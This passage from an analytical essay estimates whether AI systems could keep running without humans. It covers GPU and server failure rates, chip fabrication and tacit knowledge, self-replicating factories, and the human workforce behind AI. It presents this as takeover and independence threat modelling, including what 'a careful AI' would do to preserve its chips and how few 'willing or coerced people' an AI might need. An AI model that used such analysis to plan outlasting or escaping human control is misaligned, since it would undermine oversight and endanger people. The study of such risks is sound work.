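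A more recent Meta run had a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight GPUs to a server, these faults come to about 3.3% of GPUs a year. The engineers attribute part of the improvement to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly, so the rate applies to a fleet that people were maintaining.

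### Servers fail sooner than chips

A working chip is useless in a broken server, and servers fail more often than chips do. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the figures that Meta uses to plan its clusters. Each rack holds 72 GPUs on 36 trays. A given tray fails about once every 20,000 hours, so a rack loses one about every 23 days. A fault affecting the whole rack happens about once every 10,000 hours. Repairs take 24 hours on average.

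If repairs stopped and every fault were permanent, the share of GPUs still running after *h* hours would be about e^(−*h*/20,000 − *h*/10,000). That is 27% after one year and about one in 700 after five years. The real decline would be slower because software clears some faults automatically, but an untended data center would probably lose most of its computing power within a few years while most of its GPUs still worked. A robot that could swap trays, cables and power supplies would bring most of them back into use.

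Cooling is a similar problem, because fans, pumps and chillers have moving parts and a rack of modern GPUs overheats quickly without them. Salpekar and colleagues attribute only 2 of their 678 interruptions to system cooling, but technicians were maintaining that equipment. A careful AI would probably stop relying on the building's cooling system, spread its chips out and run them slowly in moving air.

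Computer clusters also depend on people to monitor and repair them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for two and a half years and found that servers were available 99.5% of the time. Engineers achieved this by watching for errors, resetting or rebooting machines, and replacing GPUs that kept failing. In one case, a memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. An AI could use software to do the monitoring and most of the rebooting, but it would need a robot or a person to replace a GPU.

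Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong answers. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that such faults caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. An AI running on old chips would have to check its own calculations, for example by running important ones twice on different machines. These checks would use some of its remaining computing power.

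### Chips left after thirty years

If an AI starts with 10 million chips and a fraction *r* of the working ones fails permanently each year, the share still working after *t* years is about e^(−*rt*). After 30 years, about 670,000 chips would be left at a failure rate of 9% a year, or 5.5 million at 2%.

The table applies the same formula to failure rates from working machines. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, which matches the rate in the Llama 3 run when interruptions of every cause are counted. The 4% rate comes from Titan, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where about 22% of one large batch of GPUs failed in under seven years.

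| Source of the rate | Failures a year | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all interruptions | 17.5% | 1.7 million | 52,000 |
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 4.1 million | 670,000 |
| Titan, failed GPUs | 4% | 6.7 million | 3.0 million |
| Salpekar and colleagues, GPU and memory faults | 3.3% | 7.2 million | 3.7 million |
| The same, if a restart cured 73% | 0.9% | 9.1 million | 7.6 million |

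The top row is far too pessimistic about chips, because it counts software bugs and network faults as dead GPUs. It happens to match the AI Impacts estimate, since 50,000 hours is 5.7 years. The bottom row is probably too optimistic over 30 years, because it assumes old chips fail no more often than new ones.

In a similar online argument, another commenter guessed that half of all chips would still work after several decades, and longer if they weren't in use. A half-life of 30 years corresponds to a failure rate of 2.3% a year. The lower rates in the table make that plausible for fairly new chips. They provide little evidence about whether billions of processors would still be usable after a century, as the commenter also claimed, because nobody has run a modern GPU for even 25 years.

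### Why old chips break the formula

The formula assumes that a working chip's chance of failing on any given day stays the same as it ages. In practice, machines fail more often at first because of manufacturing defects, less often for a while after that, and then more often again as parts wear out.

The Titan supercomputer shows that early failure rates can understate later losses. It ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years, and operators recorded failures and running times for more than 30,000, including replacements. Goedecke reports that in the best-cooled part of the cabinets, over 95% of GPUs were still working after three years. If they had kept failing at a constant rate of about 1.7% a year, which fits that result, 90% would have survived six years. About 90% or more of the best-placed GPUs in that part did, but only a little over 60% of the worst-placed ones.

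Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. Failures were more common where the air was warmer and where the scheduler gave GPUs more work. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, counted 4,220 failures among 19,319 GPUs from the older batch. One type of failure peaked at around three and a half years, and the other peaked twice, which might mean it had two causes.

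A minor component had therefore disabled thousands of otherwise usable processors. Identical boards share weaknesses, so an AI with 10 million chips of one model could lose many of them within a few years of each other. A mixture of chip models would be safer. The original study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), reports that Titan's GPUs needed three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Without people, robots would have had to do that work.

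Allowing for aging means replacing the constant *r* with a rate *h*(*t*) that changes over time. The surviving share is then e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly rates up to that point (strictly, the integral of *h*). Min, Wang and Chen (2026) use this form in *SSH-Net*, with a separate rate for each cause of failure. Suppose that chips fail at 2% a year for the first ten years and that the rate then rises steadily by one percentage point a year. After 30 years, *H* is 0.6 from the original 2% plus 2.0 from aging. Of 10 million chips, about 740,000 would be left, which is close to the pessimistic example, compared with 5.5 million in the optimistic example, where the rate stays at 2%.

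Running chips gently can slow their wear. Engineers often describe heat-driven wear with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of damage is proportional to e^(−*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*), where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy needed to start the damaging process. With *E* at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, cooling a chip from 80 to 70 °C roughly halves the rate of wear. Byrnes's plan to run GPUs far below their rated temperature therefore makes sense. It would do less for faults with other causes, such as solder joints that crack because the chip heats every morning and cools every night.

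Storing chips unused also slows their aging but doesn't stop it. Damp or polluted air corrodes a board even when it is switched off, and flash memory slowly loses its contents without power. Sealed chips in a dry warehouse would probably outlast those in a data center with a leaking roof. An AI that ran a tenth of its chips and kept the rest dry would have less computing power at first, but more later, than if it ran them all at once.

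### What an AI would need to last for decades

The long estimates depend on independent power, gentle use, salvage, robots that can make repairs, and an AI that runs on few chips. For today's largest models, gentle use would be the easiest of these to arrange, because an AI that controlled its own servers could slow them with a software setting. Operators now run their chips hard, and *LLM-PRISM* warns that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests missed.

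AI systems could try to salvage chips from other computers. Fortune (2025) described a proposal to link unused processors in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers, and noted that even those in game consoles could work. Such a network can keep running when some of its computers fail, but it can be slower than a cluster in one building. It also needs an internet connection, which would go down along with the grid. Robots would then have to collect the chips in one place.

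Large models would also be hard to fit on household chips. Salpekar and colleagues describe one with 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 11 B200s. On an ordinary street, robots would more typically find home GPUs with 16 gigabytes, and the same model would need 125 of those, with fast connections between them. A single chip, as in Byrnes's essay, therefore couldn't hold a model of this size, though it might be enough for the much more efficient kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind.

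Eleven chips is still far fewer than a data center has. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, but running one copy takes perhaps a single rack, which weakens the reader's objection about computing hardware. Power is more of a constraint. A B200 draws about a kilowatt at full load. The floating plant's first-year output averages 24% of its rated power, and at that ratio a 400-watt panel would average about 95 watts over day and night. Eleven B200s would need more than a hundred such panels, plus batteries and cooling. A small solar farm could supply this, but the largest models run in data centers that depend on the grid or on fuel deliveries, and few of those could switch to solar without someone rewiring them.

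Even the pessimistic estimate of 670,000 chips after 30 years would be enough to run about 60,000 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model, if the chips were all B200s and the AI could power and connect them. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to stop an AI in its first decade without people. A more likely cause is the failure of a converter, pump or cable that no robot could replace. People still do nearly all of these replacements, and an AI that lost them today would have little chance of keeping even one rack running for 30 years.

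## Making replacement chips without human experts

An AI that kept its old chips running for decades would still have to make new ones eventually. Writers on the subject usually consider chips the hardest part of the stack to replace. A robot in a decent workshop could make a bracket, a cable or a crude electric motor from scrap, but even a highly skilled one couldn't make a modern processor there, because that takes hundreds of specialized machines and materials that few companies know how to purify.

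### Why chips are so hard to make

Each layer of a chip has to line up with the layer beneath it to within a few nanometers, and one stray particle can ruin a circuit. Small errors also compound. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves a chip undamaged 99.9% of the time, the yield, or share of chips that work, would be 0.999<sup>500</sup>, about 61%. At 99% per step, it would be 0.7%. A newcomer who does every step nearly right therefore gets almost no working chips and has few clues about which steps to fix.

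Only a few companies make chipmaking machines. TSMC listed six of them as suppliers to its Arizona plant: ASML, Tokyo Electron, KLA, Applied Materials, ASM and Lam Research. The table shows roughly what these companies and a few others provide, and what each stage uses up.

| Stage | Main toolmakers | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Depositing films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ASM, Tokyo Electron | Very pure gases and metals |
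| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Light-sensitive resist, developer, solvents |
| Printing the pattern | ASML; Nikon and Canon for coarser layers | Patterned masks, light-source parts |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Fluorine and chlorine gases, chamber linings |
| Firing in ions | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Boron, phosphorus and arsenic compounds |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Abrasive slurry and pads |
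| Inspecting | KLA | Lamps, lasers and reference samples |

Stockpiled supplies would help less in a chip fab than in a data center. Resist, the coating that records the pattern, usually keeps for about six months to a year, and most of it comes from a handful of Japanese companies. The plasma that etches the wafer also erodes the chamber, so technicians regularly replace its linings. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make their light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Some of the tin lands on the nearest mirror, which engineers eventually have to replace with one from Zeiss, the German optics company. An AI that took over a well-stocked fab would have perhaps a year before it needed fresh chemicals, and might need some spare parts much sooner.

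Turning a finished wafer into working AI chips also requires fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity, and a package that joins the memory to the processor. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC has made wafers in Arizona since 2024 but began early work on its first advanced packaging plant there only in 2026.

### Machines that build themselves

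Closure is the share of a production system's parts and materials that the system can make itself. The idea comes from the theory of self-reproducing machines, which John von Neumann began in the 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts and carrying a tape of instructions. The machine follows the tape, picking up parts and throwing back any that aren't the one it needs next, until it has assembled a second machine. It then copies the tape into the second machine and switches it on.

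The machine follows the tape to build the body, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers skeptics who had objected that a complete self-description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann later worked out a mathematical version on an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbors. He proved that a pattern on this grid could compute anything a computer can and build any pattern of a certain kind, including itself.

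The proof shows that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but the machine in the sea doesn't have to make its own parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes an extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. An AI that copies itself onto rented servers similarly relies on hardware it didn't make.

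The book is the report of a 1980 NASA summer study. One of its teams designed a factory for the Moon that would start as a 100-ton "seed", take a year to unpack itself, and then produce 100 tons a year of the materials it was made of. The team split closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has to shape everything it consists of, power the work, and control it. For parts, the designers would have to ask whether the factory could make every kind, in large enough numbers, and fast enough.

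Making a missing part tends to require other parts that are also missing. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a grinding machine, which has a motor, an abrasive wheel and bearings of its own. If each part adds an average of *m* new kinds of part to the list of what's missing, a list that starts with *N* parts grows to *N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …). When *m* is below 1, the total is *N*/(1 − *m*), so the list doubles if *m* is 0.5 and becomes 20 times as long if *m* is 0.95. When *m* is 1 or more, the list grows without limit.

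There is a simple argument that the list must end. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA study by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro from the same year, examined how a system could produce all its own parts. As Freitas and Gilbreath summarize the reasoning, all the machines in the world contain a finite number of parts, so a finite set of operations can make them, and a finite set of machines can perform those operations. Human industry as a whole has closure in this sense. But that finite set could include a large share of the world's factories, and the NASA team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

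### The last few percent

Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves estimated that the factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. Engineers called the remaining parts "vitamin parts". These parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, are light and hard to make, so shipping them from Earth would be cheaper than making them in space.

The NASA team's own figures cover only raw materials, by weight. For each chemical element, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to get enough of it for one kilogram of machinery. The formula is *O*/(*E* × *I*), where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminum, so a kilogram of machinery that is 10% aluminum would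 need 1.6 kilograms of soil. The same soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a kilogram of machinery that is 0.1% copper would need 75 kilograms.

The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the scarcest one determines the total. The team tried three possible compositions for the machinery.

| Recipe | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
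| Average US use of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial use, 1972 to 1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. The team estimated that the final few percent would require 10 to 1,000 times as much digging. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on the same design, put the upper end at 10,000, but the totals in the table fit 1,000 better.

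These numbers don't carry over to an AI on Earth, where ore deposits are far richer in copper than lunar soil. The lopsidedness probably does carry over, and measuring by weight understates it for AI. The silicon in an Nvidia B200 weighs about three grams. A system that made everything except its chips would make well over 99% of its parts by weight, but it would still stop when the chips ran out.

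Electronics were difficult for the lunar design too. Freitas and Zachary describe how the factory would cast parts and finish them with lasers, but they leave electronics to a separate paper. A rough estimate at the time put the electronics plant at about 7 of the seed's 100 tons. One modern EUV machine weighs more than the entire seed. The 1980 designers had much simpler chips in mind, which might be good enough to control a mining robot but not to run a large AI model.

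In a more recent proposal for closing the gap, *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, the space engineer Alex Ellery suggests that 3D printing motors and electronics could make a general-purpose, self-copying factory possible. Such a factory could print simple controllers instead of importing them, but no printer comes close to the 208 billion transistors in a B200.

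The NASA team recommended 90 to 95% closure where that was cheaper, with the rest imported from Earth. It also allowed for people on Earth to supervise the factory or steer its machines, so information could come from outside too. An AI without people would have no outside source of either. But it would inherit an industry that already makes all its own machines, so most of the matter and energy problems would be solved from the start. It would lack the labor and knowledge that workers had contributed.

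### If every chip worker vanished

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee asked how much of that knowledge exists outside people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. This is tacit knowledge, working skill that nobody has written down.

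Lee's scenario is less severe than the one in Cotra's definition, because billions of people would survive, including physicists, chemists and toolmakers, and the rest of the economy would support them. It is severe in a different way, because the staff of the companies that make chipmaking equipment would be gone too. ASML's trouble with lost documentation for its 1990s machines is a small, real example of the problem Lee describes, and it happened at a company that still has its staff and has good reason to keep records.

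Cotra gave two replies. The first was that AI companies will have trained their systems on this knowledge before anyone needs it, because automating the Taiwanese engineer's work will be profitable. The second was that AI systems may become so good at learning that they won't need such training. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure an automated fab would be much more profitable, since it would save several thousand salaries but might not run dramatically faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. The cost of a fab supports Cotra's argument. Bown and Wang (2024) put a new one at around $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $11 million a day, so an AI that got a new fab into full production a month sooner would be worth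 over $300 million to its owner. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, and suggested that the main obstacle to building them might be the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America. If so, companies would pay most to teach AI the tacit knowledge that Lee expects it to lack.

The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier of Asterisk, who moderated the conversation, asked about the thousands of components that go into chipmaking, since automating the production of many of them would bring in much less money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at once. General training may teach robots to handle parts and turn valves, but it is harder to see how it would teach an AI how one company keeps its resist free of metal traces if the company has never released the data.

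### What happened in Arizona

TSMC's factory in Phoenix is a good test of how well chipmaking knowledge transfers. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) reports that hundreds of young American recruits began arriving in Taiwan in April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training at a working factory. The recruits had engineering degrees, but TSMC evidently didn't think manuals would be enough to teach them the work.

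Even so, the company fell behind. It had planned to start full production in 2024, but Fortune (2023) reported that it was moving the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers. Fortune (2024) later specified that it lacked workers who could install advanced equipment. In April 2024, Gruber (2024) quoted the journalist Viola Zhou's account that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

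Production in Arizona then went well. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says the first fab has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Fortune had reported in October 2024 that its yields were higher than Taiwan's. In May 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* quoted a Taiwanese official describing mass production there as "succeeding on the first try". But TSMC had sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year postings. Those postings are now ending, and TSMC may try to extend some of them because experienced people are still scarce locally.

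The economist Pinelopi Goldberg explained the success in a column for the Taipei Times (2024), drawing on *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), which examines how chipmakers learn from experience. This learning is specific to the firm more than to any one generation of chips. A new plant in another country can therefore do well if it builds on its parent company's experience, but would struggle if it had to start from scratch.

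Lee's thought experiment gives newcomers the machines and the books but no help from the parent company. TSMC's Arizona plant shows that chipmaking skill isn't tied to Taiwan and that capable newcomers can learn a good deal of it in 18 months by working beside people who have it. It provides little evidence about newcomers without that help. If anything, the number of engineers TSMC sent supports Lee, because sending only the documents would have cost far less.

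China comes somewhat closer to Lee's case. In the 2024 column, Goldberg wrote that China had failed to reach the frontier, despite heavy government support, because it lacked access to foreign technology. Export controls kept out the best machines as well as the know-how, which makes the comparison less clear. China also had some expertise to build on. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei's phones by 2023, but one of its two chief executives had been a senior TSMC engineer.

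Cotra's first reply holds up well against this record, provided that the AI learns while the experts are still at work. An AI could observe every shift and read every machine's log, which no trainee in Tainan could do. The second reply, about learning from scratch, faces the problem that a chip factory takes a long time to start up, even for a company with all the experts and responsive suppliers. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), the company planned to install equipment from the summer of 2026, after which it can take up to a year to qualify the lines and raise output. GeekRadar gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production.

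A very capable AI might think of the right experiment much faster than TSMC's engineers, but if a wafer takes up to six months to finish, ten full trials in a row could take five years. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations at once, and an AI would do the same. Each trial would also use up wafers, resist and chamber parts that the AI couldn't yet replace. An AI that first entered a fab after everyone had left might need decades, as Lee suggests, but if it had already been running fabs for several years, it might need little more than the time to replace the manual work people did.

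### A much simpler chip industry

Steven Byrnes argues that an AI wouldn't have to rebuild the present chip industry, which people have shaped to make chips cheaply at enormous scale. He thinks a minimal version would be much simpler. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a pattern on the wafer with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it with light. It can draw finer lines than EUV and, in Byrnes's words, is "a zillion times easier to build", but it is extremely slow. An AI with plenty of time might make up for that by filling square kilometers of warehouse with millions of these machines, which no company would do.

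The time to write a layer is roughly the electric charge the resist needs divided by the beam's current. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters. If the beam has to expose half of it at a typical dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, the resist needs about 0.035 coulombs. A 10-nanoampere beam would take 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days, to deliver that charge. ASML rates the NXE:3800E, one of its recent EUV machines, at 220 wafers an hour, so matching it would take about 216,000 single-beam machines.

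Machines with many beams are faster. Chipmakers already use electron beams to write masks, the master patterns that light copies onto wafers. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication makes mask writers with about 262,000 beams, and each machine covers about 130 square centimeters in about ten hours. Mapper, a Dutch company, designed a 65,000-beam machine to write directly on wafers at a rate of one wafer an hour, though with much coarser lines than EUV can print.

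| Machine | Time per layer on one wafer | Number to match one EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE:3800E | 16 seconds | 1 |
| Mapper, design target | 1 hour | 220 |
| IMS mask writer, at its mask-writing speed | 54 hours | 12,000 |
| Single beam, 10 nanoamperes | 41 days | 216,000 |

Byrnes's description of the warehouse is about right for the simplest machines. Matching one EUV machine would take 216,000 of them. At five square meters and five kilowatts each, they would cover about a square kilometer and draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The faster designs need far less room, but they are not vastly easier to build. Mapper, which was developing one, went bankrupt in 2018 after nearly two decades of work, and ASML bought its patents.

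But a small AI population wouldn't need to match the output of an EUV machine. Suppose it ran on 10,000 chips like the B200 and had to replace a sixth of them every year. Each chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and a wafer holds about 60 such pieces, so the AI would need 56 perfect wafers a year. If each wafer has 60 patterned layers, about 370 single-beam machines could write them all. If only one chip in five worked, it would take fewer than 1,900. Memory chips would add to this, and a population running on 10 million chips would need a thousand times as many machines. Still, a modest industry could build a few thousand slow machines, which makes Byrnes's argument stronger than the comparison with EUV suggests.

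Closure matters here too, because electron-beam machines contain chips. At the rate in this example, a single-beam machine would need almost seven years to write all 60 layers of one wafer. That wafer could hold thousands of the small chips that control such machines, so the machines could replace their own electronics and have many chips left over. But the machines would have to last for years, including their pumps, power supplies and electron sources.

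The bigger problem is that an electron beam replaces only the printing stage. Writing directly on the wafer removes the need for masks and for the tin, lasers and mirrors of the EUV machine, but the AI would still need pure silicon, fresh resist, and machines to deposit, etch, implant, polish, inspect and package. Byrnes could reply that slow, simple versions of these machines exist too. University laboratories make working circuits with them, and in 2021 the hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage. But the universities and Zeloof bought their wafers, and 1,200 transistors is far short of 208 billion. In a similar online discussion, a reader doubted that robots could build up an industry from salvage, suspecting that each generation of machines would lose some reliability and finesse. That loss isn't inevitable, since toolmakers have often used coarse machines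 to make finer ones, but doing so took expertise.

### Skills that nobody has tried

The AI Impacts warning about untested skills also applies to this kind of plan, even if the plan looks good on paper. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it. AI Impacts observes that most people have hands physically capable of any manual trade, yet learning a trade is still hard. People could ask an AI to demonstrate that it can rebuild itself, for example by designing a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself, but AI Impacts considers this request obviously dangerous.

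AI may get this practice through the ordinary chip business, even if nobody intends to provide it. If fabs and their toolmakers automate as quickly as Cotra expects, the AI would be making chips for paying customers and would not need to practice in secret. Everyone, including the AI, could tell from the yield figures how well it was doing.

This answers much of the objection, but commercial work leaves some things untested. Each company would automate its own plant and keep buying everything else, so a fab could run for a year with nobody inside and still depend on weekly deliveries of photoresist and an ASML engineer on call. Nobody has a commercial reason to cut off all the suppliers at once, or to shut down a whole region's fabs to see whether machines could restart them.

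Commercial work would also give an AI experience with a different kind of factory from the one in Byrnes's plan. Companies will automate EUV machines because those make money, but by Byrnes's own account none would ever build the warehouse of electron beams. An AI that relied on the EUV industry would know it well but would have to maintain the supply of products that now come from thousands of suppliers. If it fell back on electron beams instead, it would have far fewer things to make, but it would be making most of them for the first time.

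## How many people the AI supply chain still needs

Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI production stack, showing what people and robots do at each step. She would then track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. In a conversation with Lee, she guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. If so, about 99% of the world's eight billion people could disappear without stopping AI, provided that the right people were left.

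The supply chain would depend heavily on which people were left. Suppose there are 1,000 essential jobs, and only three people in the world can do each of them. If half of humanity vanished at random, about 125 of those jobs would have nobody to do them. Even a random loss of one person in ten would leave about one job unfilled, and that might be enough to stop chip production. AI could therefore lose far fewer people without warning than it could do without if someone chose who stayed and had time to reorganize the work.

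Cotra wants the number partly because it bears on whether AI systems could take control. An AI that depended on a million people would need a very large group to cooperate, but if it depended on a few hundred, a handful of willing or coerced people might be enough.

### A rough count

Nobody seems to have published the map Cotra wants, so the table below uses figures that several organizations compiled for other purposes. The SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, projects that the chip industry will need 2.6 million workers by 2030. Regional figures on an undated map on the same page add up to about 2.2 million, so 2.6 million may be a little high for today. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, forecast that data centers would need about 2.3 million staff in 2025. The other workforce figures are the International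 Labour Organization's estimates for 2020.

| Sector | Workers worldwide | Share assigned to AI | Workers assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their suppliers | 2.6 million | All | 2.6 million |
| Data centers | 2.3 million | All | 2.3 million |
| Electricity and other utilities | 27 million | 1.5% | 0.4 million |
| Mining | 22 million | 1% | 0.2 million |
| Transport, storage and communication | 204 million | 1% | 2.0 million |
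| Construction | 257 million | 1% | 2.6 million |
| Total | 515 million | | 10 million |

The 1.5% is the International Energy Agency's estimate of data centers' share of world electricity use in 2024. The 1% for mining, transport and construction is a guess, and probably a generous one, since companies spent roughly half a percent of world output on data centers in 2025. At 2%, the total would be 15 million people.

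Ten million is at the bottom of Cotra's range, but the count has large errors in both directions. It counts every chip worker and data center technician as working for AI, although many chips go into phones and cars and many data centers mostly run websites and business software. It also leaves out most of manufacturing, including the factories that make steel, pumps and transformers. The labor organization counted 463 million people in manufacturing, and including 1% of them would add nearly 5 million. The count also omits the farmers, doctors and teachers all these workers depend on.

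A more basic problem is that 1.5% of the world's electricity workers couldn't supply 1.5% of its electricity through the existing grids. A control room needs a full shift and a line crew has to repair the whole line, even if data centers are the only customers left. The surviving workers would have to abandon most of the network and run only a few power stations near the fabs and data centers. With careful planning, that might take fewer people than the table suggests, but otherwise AI might need most of the electricity workforce just to keep its current supply.

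Counting every worker in each sector as part of the AI supply chain gives 515 million people, about fifty times as many. Lee was similarly uncertain when Cotra asked how few people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. He didn't know whether it was millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

### Where AI's supply chain ends

In the same conversation, Clara Collier told Cotra that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Job counts for the US chip industry vary widely depending on which jobs are included. Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* reports the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of nearly 2 million US jobs that the industry supports directly and indirectly. An earlier study for the association, by Oxford Economics, counted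 277,000 direct jobs and found that each one supported 5.7 others.

If that ratio held worldwide, 2.6 million chip workers would correspond to about 17 million jobs, which would put chips alone within Cotra's range. But the 5.7 figure includes jobs that exist because chip workers spend their wages, such as waiting tables. An AI would still need people to provide food for the engineers, but not restaurants.

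Tracing spending has a similar drawback, because it shows which industries would lose business if data centers closed, not which ones data centers need in order to run. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post that uses US government data on what nearly 400 industries buy from one another, assumes that a data center operator spends about 45% of its revenue on purchases from other industries, including advertising, real estate and computer services. Electricity takes only 3.8% of revenue. An AI with no customers could stop advertising immediately, but it would shut down without electricity.

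To make a proper count, someone would have to take one working server, list every part and supply it needs over its lifetime, and find out who makes each one and what those makers need in turn. The list would grow like the list of missing parts in the lunar factory, and many of its branches would end in ordinary industries such as trucking and cement.

### How automated the main links are

In modern fabs, overhead vehicles already carry wafers between tools in sealed pods, and software assigns each pod to a tool. TSMC has been extending this system to connect separate fab areas. AnandTech's *TSMC Opens Advanced Backend Packaging Fab for AI and HPC Products* describes a packaging plant with more than 32 kilometers of automated handling.

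Automating even a simple manual job can take years, though. In 2015 TSMC began developing a system to unpack blank wafers from its suppliers, a job employees had done by hand. According to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, the company reduced the work to 16 automated steps and got 21 wafer suppliers to standardize their packing. The system now unpacks wafers successfully 99% of the time, and people presumably handle the rest.

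Maintenance is much further behind. *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* (Shim, April 2026) summarizes the trade association's study of preventive maintenance, which means routinely inspecting, calibrating and replacing parts before they fail. Fabs still do much of it by hand. More than 97% of component logistics (how parts are packed, stored and delivered) isn't designed for robots. According to the study, machine designs, packaging and incompatible data formats hold back automation more than any limit of technology does. The study also found that the industry takes more than eight years, on average, to put common standards to use in factories after recognizing that it needs them.

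That makes some of the chipmakers' targets look ambitious. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) reports that the Korean memory maker plans to have a fab that largely runs itself by 2030. The company says its AI tools have already cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, but that some areas still depend heavily on people. Samsung aims to have no people in its fabs by the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. In March 2026 Samsung showed a video of a mobile robot bringing parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid robot inspecting it. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes the video as a roadmap, so it is evidence of Samsung's plans and not of what its fabs do now.

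TSMC's staff figures show how automation has affected its workforce so far. The company's revenue rose by 32% in Taiwan dollars from 2024 to 2025.

| TSMC employees | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| All employees | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

Revenue per technician therefore rose by 29%, although higher prices and a more valuable mix of chips probably explain part of that. TSMC added about eight professionals, a group that includes its engineers, for every extra technician. If automation were making the company independent of human expertise, the number of professionals should eventually stop growing, and it hasn't. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports SEMI's projection that the industry as a whole will need around a million additional skilled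 workers by 2030.

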